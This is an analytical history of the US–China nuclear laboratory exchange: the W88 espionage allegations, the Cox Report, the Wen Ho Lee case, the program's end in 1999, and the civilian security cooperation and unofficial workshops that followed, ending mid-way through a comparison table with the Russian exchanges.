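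The investigation and the exchange both continued for the next three years. Sandy Berger, then the deputy national security adviser, heard about the case in April 1996. The intelligence committees of both houses of Congress received a similar briefing that July, and neither raised an alarm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*. Hecker writes that President Clinton learned of the case in July 1997, while the Arms Control Association puts his briefing in early 1998. In February 1998 Clinton ordered tighter security at the laboratories. That summer American and CAEP scientists held their joint demonstration near Beijing, and nobody in the government seems to have treated the W88 document as a reason to stop them.

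Congress became involved in June 1998, when the House set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate two American satellite companies, Loral and Hughes. Three launches of their satellites on Chinese rockets had failed, and the companies' engineers had advised on the causes, which might have helped China improve its missiles. The committee added the weapons laboratories to its inquiry in October, and its five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously approved a classified report on 30 December. It had spent less than three months on the nuclear allegations, and the Arms Control Association describes the record on them as "much thinner" than the record on the two companies. Public debate had moved to warheads by the time Loral and Hughes paid $14 million and $32 million to settle the charges against them.

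Reporters had the outline of the W88 story by January 1999. On 6 March the New York Times ran a 4,000-word front-page article alleging that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos and that the FBI suspected a Chinese American scientist there. Two days later the government announced that it had dismissed the scientist, Wen Ho Lee. The public version of the Cox Report, about 900 pages long, came out on 25 May 1999. Congressional committees held 53 hearings on the allegations between March 1999 and October 2000.

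The House Select Committee judged that the weapons laboratories "almost certainly remain penetrated" by China. It accused China of stealing classified information on seven warheads, including every type then deployed on American ballistic missiles, and on the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation. These findings do not show that Chinese visitors took the information. That would require evidence that China had classified warhead information, that the information came from the weapons laboratories, and that it got out through the exchange. The evidence is weaker for each of these claims than for the one before.

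### What China obtained

At the committee's urging, the intelligence agencies assessed the damage. Robert Walpole, a senior intelligence officer, led a team that included weapons designers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Some people in Washington worried that the assessment would seem meant to protect Clinton's China policy, so an outside panel under David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, reviewed the work. The panel, which included the former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, agreed with the team's findings, according to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999). Hecker credits the findings to the Jeremiah panel, though Walpole's team wrote them.

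The team concluded that China had obtained classified information on American nuclear weapons by espionage, and that this had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons. The information could have helped Chinese designers avoid approaches that would have failed. China had at least basic design information on several re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere, including the one for the W88 warhead.

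According to the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*, the analysts did not know whether China had any blueprints. They thought its designers had more likely used the information China obtained to guide their own work than to copy American warheads, and they saw no new Chinese weapon in service as a result. They also could not separate what spies had contributed from what China had learned from conferences, publications, declassified papers and its own research.

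The CIA came to believe that the informant worked for Chinese intelligence, as *The China Problem* reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1999, and the committee made this public. Nobody has established why China would reveal what it knew. Kan lists several guesses, including that Beijing wanted to make its deterrent more credible or to provoke a disruptive spy hunt in the United States. China may also have blundered, or one of its rivals may have planted the papers in Taiwan.

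Even if Chinese intelligence sent the papers, China must have had the information in order to pass it on. Only a forgery by someone else would undermine that finding. The intelligence agencies knew about the doubts and still concluded that espionage had taken place.

The strongest public criticism came from Stanford in December 1999, in a critique by Johnston and colleagues. In it, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky argued that the committee had given readers no way to tell how much China had stolen and how much it had found in public sources or worked out for itself. He also doubted that stolen computer codes would let China field a new warhead without nuclear tests, because designers adjust such codes to fit their own test data. This is a good answer to the fear about codes, but it is less useful against the W88 allegation, because China kept testing until July 1996, eight years after the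 date of the informant's document.

Nicholas Rostow, who had been the committee's deputy staff director and counsel, replied the same month, listing 50 factual errors he said he had found in the Stanford essays. He maintained that the Cox Report was accurate and that its important findings rested almost entirely on classified information. The Stanford group had already conceded that some of the justification might be classified. Outsiders cannot check Rostow's defence, but Walpole's team and the Jeremiah panel also worked from classified material and claimed much less than the committee did.

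Two Democrats on the House Select Committee, Norman Dicks and John Spratt, were also critical. They had voted for its report, but then objected to its reliance on worst cases. The committee had written that stolen secrets gave China design information "on a par with our own", which Spratt called "a reach", according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999). The committee acknowledged that China would have considerable technical difficulty making an exact copy of the W88, but argued that China could use parts of the design instead.

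Danny Stillman, one of the Los Alamos scientists who visited China in 1990, believed that China had not needed spies. He wrote a book about the Chinese program and sued the US government in 2001 for permission to publish it. He said Chinese scientists told him that they began work on small warheads in the 1970s and, after years of delay because they lacked supercomputers, succeeded with a test on 25 September 1992. But Hecker thinks the recent history of the Chinese tests supports the intelligence finding that China used stolen information to help with its own designs. His acceptance that some espionage occurred is more credible because he founded the exchange and has defended it ever since.

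### Where the information came from

Los Alamos was the obvious suspect because it had designed the W88, but many people elsewhere also had to know about the warhead. The navy had to handle it, and the companies that built the missile and the re-entry vehicle needed its size, shape and weight. According to the Los Angeles Times opinion column *Government Owes Wen Ho Lee an Apology*, thousands of people at hundreds of laboratories, military bases and contractors had access to the supposed secrets.

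After more than three years, the FBI reportedly concluded that it had focused too narrowly on one laboratory and one man, and it began a wider investigation in April 1999. By October 2000 the investigation had largely shifted to the Pentagon and its contractors. Intelligence agencies had by then decided that China had obtained more secrets about missiles, including the heat shield, than about nuclear weapons.

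Officials could not name a culprit, though they had good reason to look for one. The Arms Control Association's *Cox Panel Charges China With Extensive Nuclear Espionage* quotes Joe Lockhart, the White House spokesman, as saying the day before the Cox Report came out that he could not point to a case in which the government knew what had been stolen, who had taken it, and where it had come from and gone. Lockhart was defending the administration, but a panel under the former senator Warren Rudman reached a similar conclusion in June, even though it was harshly critical of the Energy Department, which it called a "dysfunctional bureaucracy". The panel found that the evidence in most cases supported plausible inferences about the source of a leak, "but not irrefutable proof".

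The laboratories had a history of suspected leaks. Kan describes four cases involving nuclear weapons that had become public by the spring of 1999.

| FBI case | Alleged loss | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger Trap | Neutron bomb data from Livermore | Late 1970s to early 1980s | Livermore dismissed a scientist; prosecutors lacked the evidence to charge him |
| Royal Tourist | Peter Lee's work at Los Alamos on using lasers to simulate nuclear explosions | January 1985 | Lee admitted it in December 1997 and received a year in a halfway house |
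| Kindred Spirit | W88 design information | Suspected 1984–88 | No espionage charge |
| No public code name | More neutron bomb data, which China reportedly sought | 1995 | No evidence that China improved its bomb or that a weapons laboratory was involved |

Of these suspects, only Peter Lee confessed to passing on classified nuclear information, and the Energy Department declassified the laser work in 1993. The suspects in the three older cases were American scientists from Taiwan who worked at the laboratories, not visitors from China.

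Some secrets may also have leaked without espionage. In 1979 Senator John Glenn's committee examined how foreign visitors to the public library at Los Alamos had been able to read documents that the government had declassified by mistake.

### The case against Wen Ho Lee

Wen Ho Lee first came to the FBI's notice in 1982, when he telephoned the Livermore scientist under suspicion in the neutron bomb case. He later said he had not known about that investigation. In December 1999 the Justice Department indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, some of which carried a possible life sentence. The charges concerned computer files that he had moved to a less protected system and copied. None was for giving anything to China. Three months before the indictment, an American official familiar with the case had told the Los Angeles Times that the government had no evidence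 showing that Lee had disclosed the W88 information.

Lee spent nine months in solitary confinement without bail. Prosecutors argued that his release would endanger the nuclear balance, and officials feared he might pass on secrets through coded phrases such as "the fish are biting". On 13 September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count and went free. The judge apologised to him and called the government's handling of the case an "embarrassment to our entire nation" (Hoffman, *Searching for a Wen Ho Lee Scapegoat*, Albuquerque Journal, 2000). A Senate committee had already criticised the investigation in August 1999. Its Republican chairman and senior Democrat blamed the Energy Department, the FBI and the Justice Department, and took no position on whether China had obtained the W88 design.

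Hecker calls Lee's security violations egregious and thinks he was punished too lightly. He adds that the violations went on for years while the FBI was supposed to be watching Lee. The case exposed a weakness at Los Alamos, where an employee could move sensitive files off a protected system without anyone stopping him. But it gave investigators no information about how China had learned of the W88, and the charges had no connection with the exchange.

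On 26 September 2000 the New York Times published a note of almost 2,000 words on its own coverage. The editors conceded that they had been too trusting of government sources and partisan claims and should have looked harder for weaknesses in the FBI's investigation. Hecker dates the note to January 2000, but the one he links to is from September, and Dejevsky (2000) wrote in *How The New York Times said sorry (and lost its reputation)* on 3 October that it had appeared the week before.

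According to the Bangor Daily News' *The Times of Wen Ho Lee*, the New York Times editors defended their coverage against its critics and were proud of it "on the whole". Fleeson (2000) was harsher in *Rush to Judgment*, an American Journalism Review article, and accused the paper of uncritically adopting the investigators' outlook. The laboratories' work with CAEP had ended more than a year before the editors had second thoughts.

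### Whether the exchange was the channel

The US–China lab-to-lab program could not have been the source of the W88 document, because Robert Einhorn of the State Department did not authorise the program until July 1994. The document was from 1988, and investigators suspected a leak between 1984 and 1988.

The CIA had the papers in 1995, and the program held its first workshops in 1996, so whatever information the papers contained had reached China before the laboratories did any technical work together under the program. This would be true even if Chinese intelligence had prepared them for Americans to read and put a false date on them.

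The contacts of the 1980s are harder to clear of suspicion. The committee included them in the "lab-to-lab exchanges" that it said ended in the late 1980s and resumed in 1993. Several took place during or just before the suspected period. Harold Agnew toured the Chinese test site in 1982, and John Browne, who led the physics division at Los Alamos, visited several Chinese weapons sites in 1985. Yu Min and four other CAEP scientists came to Los Alamos in June 1988. Peter Lee gave his laser secrets to Chinese scientists during a trip to China.

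Officials could not rule out a leak through conversation. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that, according to one senior intelligence official, experts did not know whether China had acquired secret documents or learned the information from careless American scientists at conferences and other gatherings. Rudman's panel thought that Chinese intelligence services had become very good at drawing out information through "seemingly innocuous" questions, and that this had worked on ill-prepared Energy Department staff. A conversation is a poor way to pass on a warhead's dimensions, but it can reveal that a certain approach works, which could save a designer years. No public evidence shows that this happened with the W88.

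The committee made a different kind of charge against the 1990s program, in passages that Di Capua (1999) quotes in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*. It wrote that senior managers from CAEP had made at least two trips to the American laboratories in the mid-to-late 1990s to collect intelligence. It argued that such visits helped China identify and approach American weapons scientists, especially outside official meetings. It also accused Chinese scientists of misleading the Americans about their aims. It gave no example of a secret lost through the program.

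Di Capua answered that everyone who set up the exchange had recognised the risk from the start, and that the committee had ignored the controls they put in place, including background checks and briefings before and after each trip. The Stanford volume, *The Cox Committee Report*, also includes his complaint that the committee had lumped contacts between weapons scientists together with contacts in high-energy physics, which has nothing to do with weapons.

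He was right that the committee's account was seriously incomplete. But good controls do not prove that nothing leaked, because a scientist may let something slip over dinner without realising it and so not report it when he gets home. The better argument for the program is that its topics involved little that scientists could let slip, and that nobody has produced a case of a leak in the nearly thirty years since.

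A second episode in Peter Lee's case shows the limits of the controls. In May 1997 he lectured at the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, CAEP's branch in Beijing, on his work using satellite radar to track submarines. He later admitted that he had failed to disclose his lectures in China. A month after the lectures, Livermore and Los Alamos agreed to work with the same institute on how gas from nuclear tests travels through the air.

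By then Lee was working for TRW, a private contractor, so the laboratories' arrangements for their own travellers would not have covered him. The committee could reasonably have cited the episode as evidence that CAEP scientists were gathering more than the program offered them. But ending the program would not have stopped his trip, and it would have closed the channel that American counterintelligence was watching while unwatched ones stayed open.

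The committee had also complained that the US government had never properly weighed the risks of scientific exchanges against their benefits, and the Jeremiah panel agreed. In the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999), the panel asked for a separate assessment of formal and informal contacts with Chinese and Russian weapons specialists. It warned that the value of these contacts for warhead safety, command and control, and preventing the spread of weapons "should not be lost in our concern about protecting secrets." Hecker writes that the government, and Congress in particular, ignored the panel.

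By mid-1999, even some people who doubted the espionage allegations opposed the exchange. Gordon Prather, a nuclear physicist, questioned the committee's findings on espionage in a report that the Republican politician Jack Kemp released that July. He thought the Energy Department had declassified so much in the 1990s that China hardly needed to spy, but he also listed the laboratory exchanges among the policies responsible for poor security.

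### How the exchange stopped

Congress began restricting nuclear cooperation with China before the Cox committee existed. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1997 barred the Energy Department from spending money on cooperation with China related to nuclear weapons, including their safety and coded locks. The next year's act banned cooperation on maintaining warheads without tests, and Congress then made that ban permanent. The banned subjects were the closest to CAEP's main work. The program's approved subjects, such as material security and test-ban monitoring, remained legal.

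The Chinese side was the first to pull back from the exchange, in 1999. The White House published its response to the committee's recommendations in early February, while the full report was still secret. That month the Chinese agencies told the program's steering committee that work on verifying the test ban would have to wait for a better time. Visits in both directions stopped. The Chinese also withdrew from an arms control meeting at one of the American laboratories, saying their presence would probably inflame passions and serve neither country. More Chinese cancellations followed.

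The February message came before the New York Times story and three months before the public Cox Report. At that point the Chinese agencies had only postponed the work, and they could have resumed it if the scandal had passed. But as the scandal grew, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson announced new security measures in March and May, and in April he shut down the classified computers at the three weapons laboratories for two weeks. According to Hecker, government agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact with the Chinese.

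On 7 May 1999, during the war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Beijing suspended its official arms control talks with Washington. Accounts that blame only the Cox Report omit the bombing, which would have made that spring a bad time for Chinese weapons scientists to visit an American laboratory even without the committee's investigation.

Hecker writes that the Chinese government terminated the cooperation, although he had good reason to blame Washington and does blame it for the climate. He describes Beijing cutting off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for the next few years, and he mentions no American order that closed the program. A Livermore summary of Di Capua's paper, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), dated 1 September, already refers to the program's "suspension" and attributes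 it to the committee's allegations, but doesn't specify who suspended it. American accusations led China to formally end the exchange, and American officials did nothing visible to prevent it.

China's decision to leave the exchange was understandable. The committee had publicly described the visits of CAEP's managers as intelligence missions, so any new delegation would have invited the same accusation, and the allegations were damaging the scientists' reputations at home. CAEP also had less to lose than its partners, because most of the approved work was marginal to its mission and it was receiving no American money. With no signed agreement, China could leave without breaking a promise.

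### New rules for foreign visitors

Complaints about visitors to the laboratories began before the scandal. In 1988 Congress's auditors reported major weaknesses in the controls on visitors, and in 1997 they asked for improvements. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the subject in October 1998. The W88 story gave the critics a much larger audience. In March 1999 Representative Jim Ryun introduced a bill to bar visitors from countries the Energy Department called sensitive, unless the energy secretary notified Congress in advance.

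On 9 June the House rejected Ryun's proposal for a two-year moratorium by 266 votes to 159. The same day it voted 428 to 0 for an amendment by Cox that put many of his committee's recommendations into the annual defence bill.

The final law, of 5 October 1999, nevertheless included an open-ended moratorium. It required background checks on foreign visitors and barred citizens of the sensitive countries from the national laboratories until three officials had certified that security was adequate: the Energy Department's head of counterintelligence, the director of the FBI and the director of central intelligence. Richardson, the energy secretary, could make exceptions case by case, and on 2 December he announced that he would start doing so, to "restore the proper balance between security and science."

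In May 1999 the list of sensitive countries had 25 names, including China, Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, India, Israel and Taiwan. A measure prompted by fears about China therefore also applied to the Russian scientists helping Americans protect uranium and plutonium. The Stanford critics wrote that the new preoccupation with security was already harming that work. They also feared that isolating the laboratories from the rest of the profession would make it harder to recruit good scientists.

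The moratorium on visitors would not have kept Peter Lee from talking in China or Wen Ho Lee from copying files, because the people the FBI had investigated were American employees with legitimate access. It could have given visitors fewer chances to cultivate American scientists, which was the danger the committee had described. Rudman's panel had criticized the Energy Department but recommended keeping the foreign visitors program because of its value to American science.

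The same law created the semi-autonomous National Nuclear Security Administration, much as Rudman's panel had proposed. Richardson had at first resisted the idea because he thought it would undermine his authority. Because he could grant exceptions, the law did not completely close the laboratories to Chinese scientists. But he would have had to approve each visitor from CAEP while Congress was still holding hearings on Chinese spying, and China had stopped sending anyone.

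## Why the exchange was not restored and what continued instead

By late 2003 relations between Washington and Beijing were unusually good. Secretary of State Colin Powell called them the best since President Nixon's first visit, and President Bush received the Chinese premier at the White House that December. Hecker, who had gone back to research at Los Alamos, thought the weapons laboratories could resume their exchange.

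### The letter General Qian wanted

Hecker got back into China with the help of John Lewis, a political scientist at Stanford University who had written a history of the Chinese bomb. CAEP had cut off the Energy Department's laboratories in 1999 but still met academics like Lewis. In January 2004 Lewis took Hecker to North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon, and on the way home Hecker met Hu Side in Beijing. Hu, by then a senior adviser to CAEP, wanted to resume technical work and was especially interested in preparing for possible terrorism at the 2008 Olympics. But CAEP had officially suspended the cooperation, and before it could resume, a senior American official would have to write to General Qian Shaojun, who now ran China's nuclear weapons research and production.

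Linton Brooks, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, had already sent such a letter in late 2003, but Qian told Hu it was not enough. The letter also had to state that past cooperation between the American laboratories and CAEP had been legal and mutually beneficial.

Brooks wanted the exchange back and tried several times in 2005 and 2006 to get the phrases "legal" and "mutually beneficial" approved. His colleagues in the Bush administration would accept "legal", which was easy to defend because the State Department had authorised the program in writing, but they rejected "mutually beneficial" because the Cox Report had convinced them that only China had gained. Brooks finally told Hecker that the Chinese would have to get over it and think about the future.

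Hu explained to Hecker why Qian would not give way. Until 1999 ordinary Chinese people had known very little about their country's nuclear weapons program. Then the Chinese media spread the American charge that its successes depended on stolen designs, and most of the public believed it. People sneered at the scientists who had built the bombs, missiles and satellites, and even the families and friends of some of them believed the story. The government held a well-publicised gala and gave the scientists medals. Hu said the affair had also hurt him and Qian personally.

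Each phrase therefore addressed a particular insult. "Legal" would have cleared the scientists of spying, and "mutually beneficial" would have acknowledged that the Americans had learned something too. The second claim was true. Pan writes that what American visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels at Lop Nur later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely. That benefit would have been awkward to describe to a Chinese general, but the letter did not need to give examples. American officials were refusing a vague sentence whose only drawback for them would have been a quarrel with Congress.

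This account of the letter rests on what Hu and Brooks told Hecker, who wanted the exchange to resume. A separate source, Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions*, partly supports it. The article reports that in 2014 Lora Saalman of the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies described American officials as more willing to restart than the Chinese, who had earlier demanded an official apology for the Cox Report. By Hecker's account, Qian had asked for less than an apology.

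The letter was not the only obstacle. In August 2004 Los Alamos drew up a cautious plan that listed the benefits, risks and safeguards for each subject, from nuclear smuggling to the physics of how materials deform. Hu liked the subjects but told Hecker that the new work could not take the old form, because government officials would play a key part, though scientists would still do the work. The Chinese side told its own people not to use the term "lab-to-lab". So even an acceptable letter would probably have brought back something closer to an ordinary government program than to the contacts Yang Fujia had arranged.

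Barack Obama said in 2008 that he supported resuming the laboratory exchanges, but his administration did not put Qian's conditions in writing either. In 2014 Hui Zhang, a physicist at Harvard, proposed starting with talks on monitoring warheads remotely and tracking shipments of nuclear material, followed by visits to selected sites if the talks went well. He also wanted Chinese specialists to watch exercises in which mock attackers test the guards at American civilian nuclear sites. Michael Auslin of the American Enterprise Institute called resuming the exchanges a possible "Trojan Horse" and objected most to letting foreigners watch the exercises. Saalman thought some of Zhang's ideas were worth exploring but that they seemed to help China more than the United States, and advocates of the exchange still had to show that it would benefit Americans.

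### Work with civilian institutes

Without the letter, American laboratories could work on nuclear security mainly with CIAE and other civilian bodies. Los Alamos led a second demonstration at CIAE in 2005, showing how to combine accounts, measurements and physical protection in one system. Brooks attended the opening with the chairman of the China Atomic Energy Authority, which oversees civilian nuclear affairs. Hecker's 2026 essay dates the event to May, but *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) dates it to October and cites CIAE's own annual report, so October may be the better date. In 1998 CAEP had helped prepare the first demonstration, but after the Cox Report China limited such work to its civilian sector.

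The Olympics produced the most concrete results. Hecker's Chinese colleagues at first told him that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China. He changed their minds over several visits by describing the September 2001 attacks and the material the Soviet Union had left at its test site in Kazakhstan. A "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosive to scatter radioactive material, was a greater worry in Beijing than a nuclear explosion. Hospitals, factories and research institutes hold such material, often with far less protection than plutonium gets.

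American and Chinese specialists improved the protection of 11 facilities at eight sites near the Olympic venues. The facilities held material with 7 million curies of radioactivity, roughly as much as a thousand cobalt machines for treating cancer, which typically hold several thousand curies each. The teams also removed thousands of radiation sources from 13 sites. Hecker gives part of the credit to Du Xiangwan, a former deputy head of CAEP, so the weapons program's senior people were still involved to some extent.

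The two governments then built a permanent training centre, the Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security, in Beijing's Fangshan district. China had promised the centre during the Nuclear Security Summits, the meetings of world leaders that Obama began in 2010, and the two governments signed the agreement in January 2011 and shared the cost. Construction finished in December 2015, and the centre opened on 18 March 2016. It trains people from China and neighbouring countries to protect and account for nuclear material, with CIAE as its main technical arm. Hecker considers it one of the most modern centres of its kind.

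The civilian route could therefore put equipment into real buildings and train the people who would use it, which the 1990s program had barely begun to do, but it could not take Americans into a weapons plant. Hecker's judgement of its effect there is inconsistent. In one passage he says the Americans do not know how much of the improvement reached the defence complex, because they had lost direct contact with it. Later he says the cooperation greatly improved security "at all Chinese nuclear sites", partly because CIAE passed its knowledge on to CAEP. The first statement is safer because, although CIAE may well have taught CAEP a good deal, no American has been able to check the vaults.

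### Contact between regulators

Civilian safety work had started before the laboratory exchange and outlasted it. In 1981 the United States began helping China build a nuclear safety regulator almost from nothing. By the late 1980s Chinese specialists were spending months or years at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, and at the national laboratories. Many later held senior posts in China and introduced American practices there.

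The NRC kept working with its Chinese counterparts after 1999, and one of its commissioners, Jeffrey Merrifield, visited China in the spring of 2001, while the Energy Department's laboratories had no contact. The NRC's work was easier to justify because the agency does not design weapons and because an accident at a Chinese reactor would damage the nuclear industry everywhere. The NRC also worked with the Energy Department on securing Chinese sites before the Olympics.

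The Americans could point to a benefit here. In 2006 Washington approved the sale to China of the AP1000, a new reactor that its American designer, Westinghouse, had struggled to sell elsewhere. China licensed and built the first AP1000s, and lessons from that work helped the American project at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where two units were complete by 2024.

Regulators could share rules, training and experience of accidents. But they had no authority over weapons plants, and their cooperation depended partly on nuclear trade that politics could stop. The Justice Department accused Chinese hackers of breaking into Westinghouse while the company was negotiating the legal transfer of its technology. In 2016 it indicted China General Nuclear, a state-owned company, for obtaining American know-how illegally. In 2018 Washington's export restrictions ended partnerships such as that between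 TerraPower, Bill Gates's reactor company, and the China National Nuclear Corporation. With fewer joint projects, the regulators presumably had less to discuss.

### Unofficial meetings

CAEP's people mostly met Americans in unofficial settings, including Track 1.5 meetings, which officials and outside experts attend without negotiating for their governments. Hu organised conferences on nuclear policy in China every two years with ISODARCO, an international educational group, and took part in long-running talks between the American and Chinese academies of sciences.

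Hecker joined Stanford in 2005 and could now deal with Hu as a professor. After each of his seven annual trips to North Korea, from 2004 to 2010, he compared notes with Hu and his colleagues in Beijing, which did not require either side to discuss its own current weapons. Hecker had seen North Korean facilities that Chinese specialists had almost never been allowed to visit, and the Chinese helped him interpret what he saw by drawing on their memory of their own early program.

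Stanford began planning a more regular program in 2013. China severely restricted its scientists' foreign travel around that time, so the meetings took place at Stanford's centre at Peking University. CAEP's Center for Strategic Studies was the main Chinese partner. The MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for most of the program, and a Defense Department project supported the first two years.

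Brandt and Hecker describe six workshops between June 2014 and October 2019. The first two dealt with terrorism. Between them, analysts studied how to detect nuclear material at ports, search a wide area for it, and develop nuclear forensics, which traces seized material to its origin. In August 2016, groups that included many young specialists from both countries invented plots in which terrorists obtained radioactive material and scattered it in a fictitious city. In December 2017, they were given different sets of radiation detectors and had to work out which set would most likely stop the plots. The last two workshops covered North Korea, including how inspectors might confirm that it had given up its weapons.

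The organisers wanted to avoid handing over sensitive technology, so they discussed threats and whole security systems instead of the design of instruments. They assumed that China could build any detector it wanted. A simple example shows how this works. Suppose a smuggler has to pass a monitor at a port and then a check on the road, which would catch him with probabilities *p* and *q*. If the two are independent, his chance of getting through both is

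(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.4, the smuggler gets through 30 per cent of the time. An analyst who expects him to hide the source behind lead might set *p* at 0.2, which raises the figure to 48 per cent. The two sides can agree on the formula and argue about what the smuggler would do without explaining how the port monitor works.

The same choice limited what the workshops could achieve. Participants did not measure plutonium or inspect vaults, and they could affect policy only by reporting to their governments. Hecker says he briefed every American administration from Bush to Biden on North Korea but had little influence on policy. He also cites a 2020 review by Brad Roberts of Livermore's Center for Global Security Research, which found that Track 1.5 talks on nuclear weapons had helped each country understand the other's doctrines and terms but had not produced lasting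 policy changes or done much to reduce mistrust.

The workshops brought CAEP analysts and American laboratory staff together again, which official channels had failed to do since 1999. Brandt and Hecker report that their Chinese colleagues found new bureaucratic ways to continue when politics seemed to rule it out. The pandemic stopped the work in early 2020. Hecker's later essay extends the series to 2022, but the project's report lists no workshop after October 2019.

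### What the Americans could no longer see

Before 1999, American weapons scientists visited China's test tunnels and its laboratories in Sichuan. Since then they have followed CAEP mostly through its publications, satellite images and intelligence. Hecker found CAEP's facilities primitive in 1994 but now thinks it can compete with the American laboratories in most of the methods used to maintain warheads without testing. Since 1999, CAEP's specialists have also kept working with Russia's weapons institutes. The Chinese arsenal has grown from a few hundred warheads to perhaps 600, and the US government expects more than 1,000 by 2030.

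A dispute over a possible Chinese nuclear test shows how hard it is for outsiders to be sure what happened. On 22 June 2020 a station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from Lop Nur, about 450 miles away. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said that it was almost certainly an explosion and looked like a nuclear test. China denies testing. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors for nuclear tests, said the mix of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion, but he could not rule out a natural event because the signal was weak and came from a single station. The organisation that runs the station found two tiny events 12 seconds apart and could not identify their cause.

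The laboratory exchange might have helped with a case like this. Its planned seismic work with the Xi'an institute could have shown how waves from small explosions travel through the rock around Lop Nur, and each side would have known whom to call with a question. But even in the best years, access did not guarantee candour, as the test during Hecker's 1994 visit showed.

The loss of direct work on China's weapons material is harder to measure because the program had never reached CAEP's own stores. Talks with the people who guarded those stores ended in 1999, as did early discussions of warhead safety, and the civilian work could not replace either.

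### "Containment Breach"

American politics has since moved further from any such conversation. On 17 December 2025 the House Select Committee on China, working with the House intelligence committee, published *Containment Breach*, a report on research funded by the Energy Department. *Containment Breach* treats the Cox Report as an early warning that the department ignored. Its background chapter repeats the 1999 claim that China used scientific exchanges to obtain sensitive technology, and presents it as something Cox's committee had documented.

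The new committee relied on published papers, and found about 4,350 from between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged the department's money or support and involved Chinese institutions. About 2,200 of them involved what it called China's "defense research and industrial base". Nearly 2,000 Chinese nationals were working at the department's 17 national laboratories in 2025. The committee also cited a review that identified more than 160 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and returned to China, some of them to work on hypersonic weapons and quieter submarines.

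Some individual cases are troubling. The committee described a professor at Stanford and its national accelerator laboratory who also held a post at a subsidiary of CAEP. In another case, Chinese sources credited an American professor's research on nitrogen with helping to develop powerful explosives.

The large totals are weaker evidence. The committee's definition of the defence base covers every university that China's defence science agency helps to administer, including large ones that do a great deal of civilian research, so a joint paper on batteries counts the same as one on explosives. Many papers also cite a laboratory's general operating contract, which, the committee complained, conceals how much support the research received. The totals show that collaboration with institutions tied to the Chinese military was common, but not how much of it helped weapons development, and the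 papers were already open to any Chinese scientist. The committee's stronger argument concerns training and access to equipment, which a published paper does not provide.

The Energy Department did not immediately answer questions about the report, according to Klepper and Tang. The next day, its head of intelligence and counterintelligence, Jay Tilden, defended the department's controls before another House committee without mentioning the report (Tilden 2025, *Testimony of Jay Tilden*). He said the department checks all foreign visitors and, since 2018, has used a matrix of sensitive technologies, including AI, to decide how far foreigners may take part in the work. He also pointed to a law for fiscal year 2025 that bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from non-public areas of the weapons laboratories and other National Nuclear Security Administration sites unless they have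 a waiver.

Tilden contradicted the committee's statement that the department does not monitor grants after awarding them, even where it has demanded special precautions. He testified that the department reviews projects when their staff or ownership changes and also monitors them continuously. He conceded that continuous monitoring needs "significantly enhanced" oversight, which suggests that the system exists but does not catch as much as it should. He opposed blanket bans because the laboratories need talented foreigners to stay ahead in AI and other fields. According to the committee, some department executives had made a much worse argument, that Chinese researchers who saw how advanced the laboratories were would go home and discourage their colleagues from competing.

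The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wanted to cut off federal science funding to researchers who work with institutions that are controlled by a hostile government and pose a security risk. The House passed his bill, but Klepper and Tang reported that Congress left it out of the annual defence act.

Hecker thinks *Containment Breach* sounds alarmingly like the Cox Report. He accepts that the United States should protect the technologies in which it still leads, but says the committee has not recognised that China has caught up in much else, so slowing China down matters less than staying ahead. This is a reasonable point about strategy, but it does not address the case of a professor with a second job at CAEP's subsidiary. Hecker's own history also supports part of the committee's argument. He writes that scientists who returned from the West taught CAEP how American laboratories connect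 experiments with computer codes, which mattered more than any particular secret.

He also describes how CAEP came to need them less. It founded a graduate school, partly to pass on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by working together and cannot fully write down. The school had 1,266 students at the end of 2021. Tighter American rules might still slow China in other fields, but for warheads they would restrict a source of expertise that CAEP has spent years learning to replace.

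## Why some exchanges lasted and others ended

By 2026 the American weapons laboratories had no official exchange with their counterparts in Russia or China, but the work with Russia had lasted twenty years and the work with China only five. Participants and scholars have proposed many reasons for the difference. Most fit one or two exchanges well but fit others poorly. The table leaves out the joint tests of 1988, which the American and Soviet governments had planned to end with the second explosion.

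| Subject | Counterparts | Money | Oversight | Earlier contact | Political sponsors | Duration | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material security | US laboratories; Russian weapons institutes and other nuclear sites | US, over $1 billion | Laboratories at first, Energy Department from 1997; Minatom, then Rosatom | Joint tests of 1988, directors' visits of 1992 | Charles Curtis, Viktor Mikhailov, Congress | 1994–2014 | Russia declined further help after the Ukraine crisis |
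| Warhead safety and security | US weapons laboratories; Sarov, Snezhinsk, VNIIA | Mostly US contracts | Joint steering committee under both governments | Same as above | Hazel O'Leary, Mikhailov | 1994–2005 | Agreement expired amid disputes over scope and liability |
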